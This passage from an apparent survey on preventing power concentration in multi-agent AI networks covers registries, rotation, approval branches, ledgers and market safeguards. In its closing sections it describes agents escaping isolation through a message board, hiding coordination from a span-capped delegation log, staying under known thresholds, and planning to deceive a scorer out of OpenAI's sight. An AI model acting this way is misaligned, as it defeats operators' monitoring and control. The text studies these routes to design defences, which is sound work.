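- **Agent Registries** check and list individual agents, adding the registry's own suffix to each agent's name.
- **Agent Resolvers** copy the listings from trusted registries and answer searches.

Several resolvers could rank the same agents differently, which would spread out the power to decide which ones get noticed. But the power to exclude becomes more concentrated, because removing one registry from the Root's list can hide all of its agents from every resolver that follows the Root. In tests of a prototype, registration took 58 milliseconds on average and a search took 25. These tests measured speed and capacity, not the concentration of power. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an agent with a valid identity may still behave badly.

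Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries can scale and prefer decentralized markets, where agents advertise tasks and others bid on them. The agent advertising a task, rather than the registry, then chooses who does it, so any bias that agent has, such as a tendency to accept the first offer, can affect the choice.

### Easier exit and portable reputation

An agent that leaves a platform or a coordinator may lose the record it built there. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues describe how the agent could keep that record as verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about its past work. A marketplace might issue one for a completed sale. The seller's agent would store it and show it to later buyers, who could check the signature but would still have to decide whether they trusted the marketplace.

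Portable records should make members' threats to leave more credible. If former members could issue credentials about a center, they could also warn recruits. Agents in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' simulations had no way to give such warnings.

If coordinators issue the credentials, one could keep a worker from leaving by refusing to vouch for it. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. Portability may also increase concentration, because a leading agent brings its record into each new market instead of starting level with everyone else.

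Tomašev and colleagues also propose a standard format for saving unfinished work, so that another agent can take over halfway through a task. This makes a failing coordinator easier to replace, but it does the same for workers, which weakens their threat to leave. Frequent switching can also send a task back and forth between barely qualified agents. The proposed remedies, waiting periods and rising fees for repeated delegation, would make leaving harder again.

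### Rotating coordinators

Rotation passes the coordinator's job to another agent after a fixed time or number of tasks, so that no agent becomes indispensable by accumulating information. AgentCity applies the idea to the people who approve decisions, none of whom may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row.

How much rotation hurts results depends partly on how well each agent plans. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the size of the orchestrator and its subagents on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters that reasoned before acting scored 23.0 with subagents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with 8 billion and 23.6 with 32 billion. Turning on the orchestrator's reasoning had a larger effect than increasing the size of the orchestrator or the subagents. Rotation among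 agents that all plan well may therefore do little harm, but one poor planner's turn could affect everyone's results.

Rotation also adds handovers over time, much as depth adds them along a chain, and agents can lose part of the network's goal at each one. A shared log of the original instructions would reduce this loss.

Dochkina found that groups of 32 agents regained their quality within one iteration after losing a hub, which suggests that changing coordinators can cause little disruption. However, every agent in this test was linked to every other, so the hub could hardly have been a bottleneck. Groups that lost a random agent recovered just as quickly.

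Term limits apply only to positions recognized in the rules. They did not apply to the successor that coordinated much of the work in July 2026, because nobody had appointed it.

### Separating assignment from approval

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) argues that no single agent should plan, carry out and evaluate the same work. Ruan calls this a "Logic Monopoly" and proposes to break it up with a "Separation of Power" among three branches. Legislation sets a task's goals and limits, execution does the work within them, and adjudication checks the output before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. The design also includes a progressive tax to discourage monopolies.

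Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical international financial settlement rather than a test on agents. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on a token called NETX, so the foundation has an interest in the design's adoption.

AgentCity, the follow-up, gives each branch of government to a different kind of actor. Agents make the rules, software applies them, and humans judge what happens. An agent's proposal for dividing up a task needs five sponsors. Agents then vote by ranking all the proposals. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% of agents must take part. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents and penalize their owners.

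The agents also depend on four "clerks", which register participants, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into code. The clerks can't vote, but the one that selects the evidence may influence the result more than any voter. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trustworthy for now and leave it to future work to consider electing them.

Ruan and Zhang's pre-registered experiment is designed to compare four versions of such an economy:

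1. no rules;
2. rules that appear only in prompts;
3. rules that software enforces;
4. the full system, with economic incentives and human judges.

The plan includes 40 runs with 200 agents, and others with 50 to 1,000. It should help show which layer makes a difference, but the language model had not yet been chosen. The plan also simulates the human judges, so it can't show how well real people would judge. With ten runs per version, only very large effects would be likely to reach statistical significance.

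Separate approval has drawbacks even if it works. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, a manager with the power to demand revisions increased token use by half without improving the reports. Approvers can also become a bottleneck. If 1,000 agents each make one assignment per hour and a person needs two minutes to review it, the network needs 34 people working without a break. If only 1% of assignments need approval, one person can handle the ten reviews each hour. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests may start to approve them without thinking, and suggest requiring approval only in critical or uncertain cases.

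### Identity and a record of each delegation

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential that ties an agent to a responsible human. In its example, Alice authorizes an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. Only that agent can use the authorization. It expires automatically, and Alice can cancel it early. AgentCity extends such ties to subagents, each of which inherits the owner of the agent that created it.

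Identity and records can limit concentration only indirectly, by letting an operator draw the delegation graph and find hubs, and by giving owners a reason to control their agents. Ruan and Zhang measure visibility as the share of links that a given person can see, and argue that a public ledger raises this share to 100% because anyone can read the ledger. That holds only if the ledger includes every link. If agents have 800 recorded links and 200 unrecorded ones, the true figure is 80%, and nobody can calculate it from the ledger alone.

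Companies may also want to keep their suppliers private. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that if A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B should monitor C and send A a signed report. A then only has to judge how well B monitors others, perhaps with the help of an outside certifier. Each additional level adds another agent whose reports the others must trust, so this method too works better in short chains.

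### Rules for a whole market

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes combining such measures at the level of a market. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. Such an economy can be intentional or emergent. It can also be permeable or impermeable, depending on how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect the economy to be emergent and highly permeable by default. They want people to design the rules in advance, because agents can act too quickly for humans to intervene in a crisis.

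One of their proposals addresses unequal starting positions by giving users equal amounts of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. This would stop wealthy users from outbidding the rest, though the researchers acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid more skillfully. They also point out that no single company controls how permeable the economy is, so many companies would have to cooperate to limit its permeability.

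Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a more extreme possibility. Artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialized agents that can together do what none could do alone. They propose four layers of defense: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Several measures would act on the network's structure:

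- Firewalls between sub-markets would force requests from one to another through a monitored gateway.
- Circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if, for example, one group monopolized resources.
- Monitors would search the network for "intelligence cores", stable groups that exchange a lot of information.
- Taxes and inspections would target agents or owners that accumulated too much power.

The gateways between sub-markets would be bottlenecks. If 1,000 agents were split evenly into ten sub-markets and chose partners at random, 90% of their links would cross a boundary. Sub-markets are practical only if most work stays inside them, as in the nearly decomposable systems Simon described.

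Tomašev and colleagues would also keep the thresholds secret and change them, because agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the enforcers are fair. The researchers recognize that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure, and that many of the measures still need to be developed.

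### Designing the structure or setting limits

The simplest way to prevent an unwanted hierarchy is to design the whole structure. In *Mozi* (2026), a drug discovery system, a supervisor plans the work and separate workers handle tasks such as research and computation. The program's code, rather than a prompt, determines which tools each worker can use, so a worker can't take over another's role. In He and colleagues' tests, the designed hub was more accurate than self-organized groups and used about half as many tokens.

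A designer has to know in advance what the work will require. Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, which holds that no organizational structure is best in all circumstances. They consider rigid hierarchies suitable for stable conditions but favor more adaptable coordination for uncertain ones.

Constraining only part of the structure is possible in such cases. Dochkina's groups did best when agents took turns in a fixed order but chose their own roles. The benefit of choosing roles depended on the model, however. In another test with eight agents, self-chosen roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's quality score by 3.5% compared with fixed roles, but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%.

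Dochkina proposes three "rings" to decide what agents may control:

- **Ring 1:** humans alone set the mission, the values and the right of agents to sit out a task.
- **Ring 2:** the system proposes metrics, governance rules and audits, and humans approve them.
- **Ring 3:** the system controls coordination settings, such as batch sizes and thresholds, and tests changes by itself.

Dochkina's framework holds that humans should have more control over why the system acts, and agents more control over how. She describes it as a theoretical model and hasn't tested it. The third ring may be its weak point, because coordination settings can determine who gains authority. A network could keep its approved mission while adopting a setting that sends every task through one agent. Limits on span, permissions and spending would therefore be safer in the second ring, where a human has to approve changes.

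### Channels that the rules don't cover

All these methods act only on links that the operator has anticipated. The agents in the July 2026 incident got around their isolation by using a message board, and the sellers in Anthropic's experiment coordinated through a public price list.

*Distributional AGI Safety* describes a similar difficulty, the "leakage problem". A sandbox has economic value only if its agents can affect the outside world, but each channel that allows this is also a potential way around the controls. Agents need only one unwanted channel, so an operator must close them all, which is difficult. If a network has 20 shared files, caches and services, and the operator has a 95% chance of securing each, the chance of securing all 20 is only 36%.

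A constraint can also make concentration harder to detect. Suppose a coordinator with a span cap of 10 posts its instructions on a public board, and 500 agents follow them. The delegation log may still show a span of 10 or less, so the operator may conclude that the cap is working.

Operators therefore need a check that doesn't depend on the log they use for enforcement. They could give one agent a harmless, unique phrase and search for it in the work of agents with no recorded communication path from the first. Finding the phrase would reveal a hidden channel, but failing to find it would be weaker evidence that none exists, since agents might have had no reason to repeat it.

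An official, monitored board might reduce agents' need to build their own. It probably would not have been enough in July, because the agents wanted to deceive the scorer and would have had reason to keep their plans for doing so off any board they knew OpenAI was reading.
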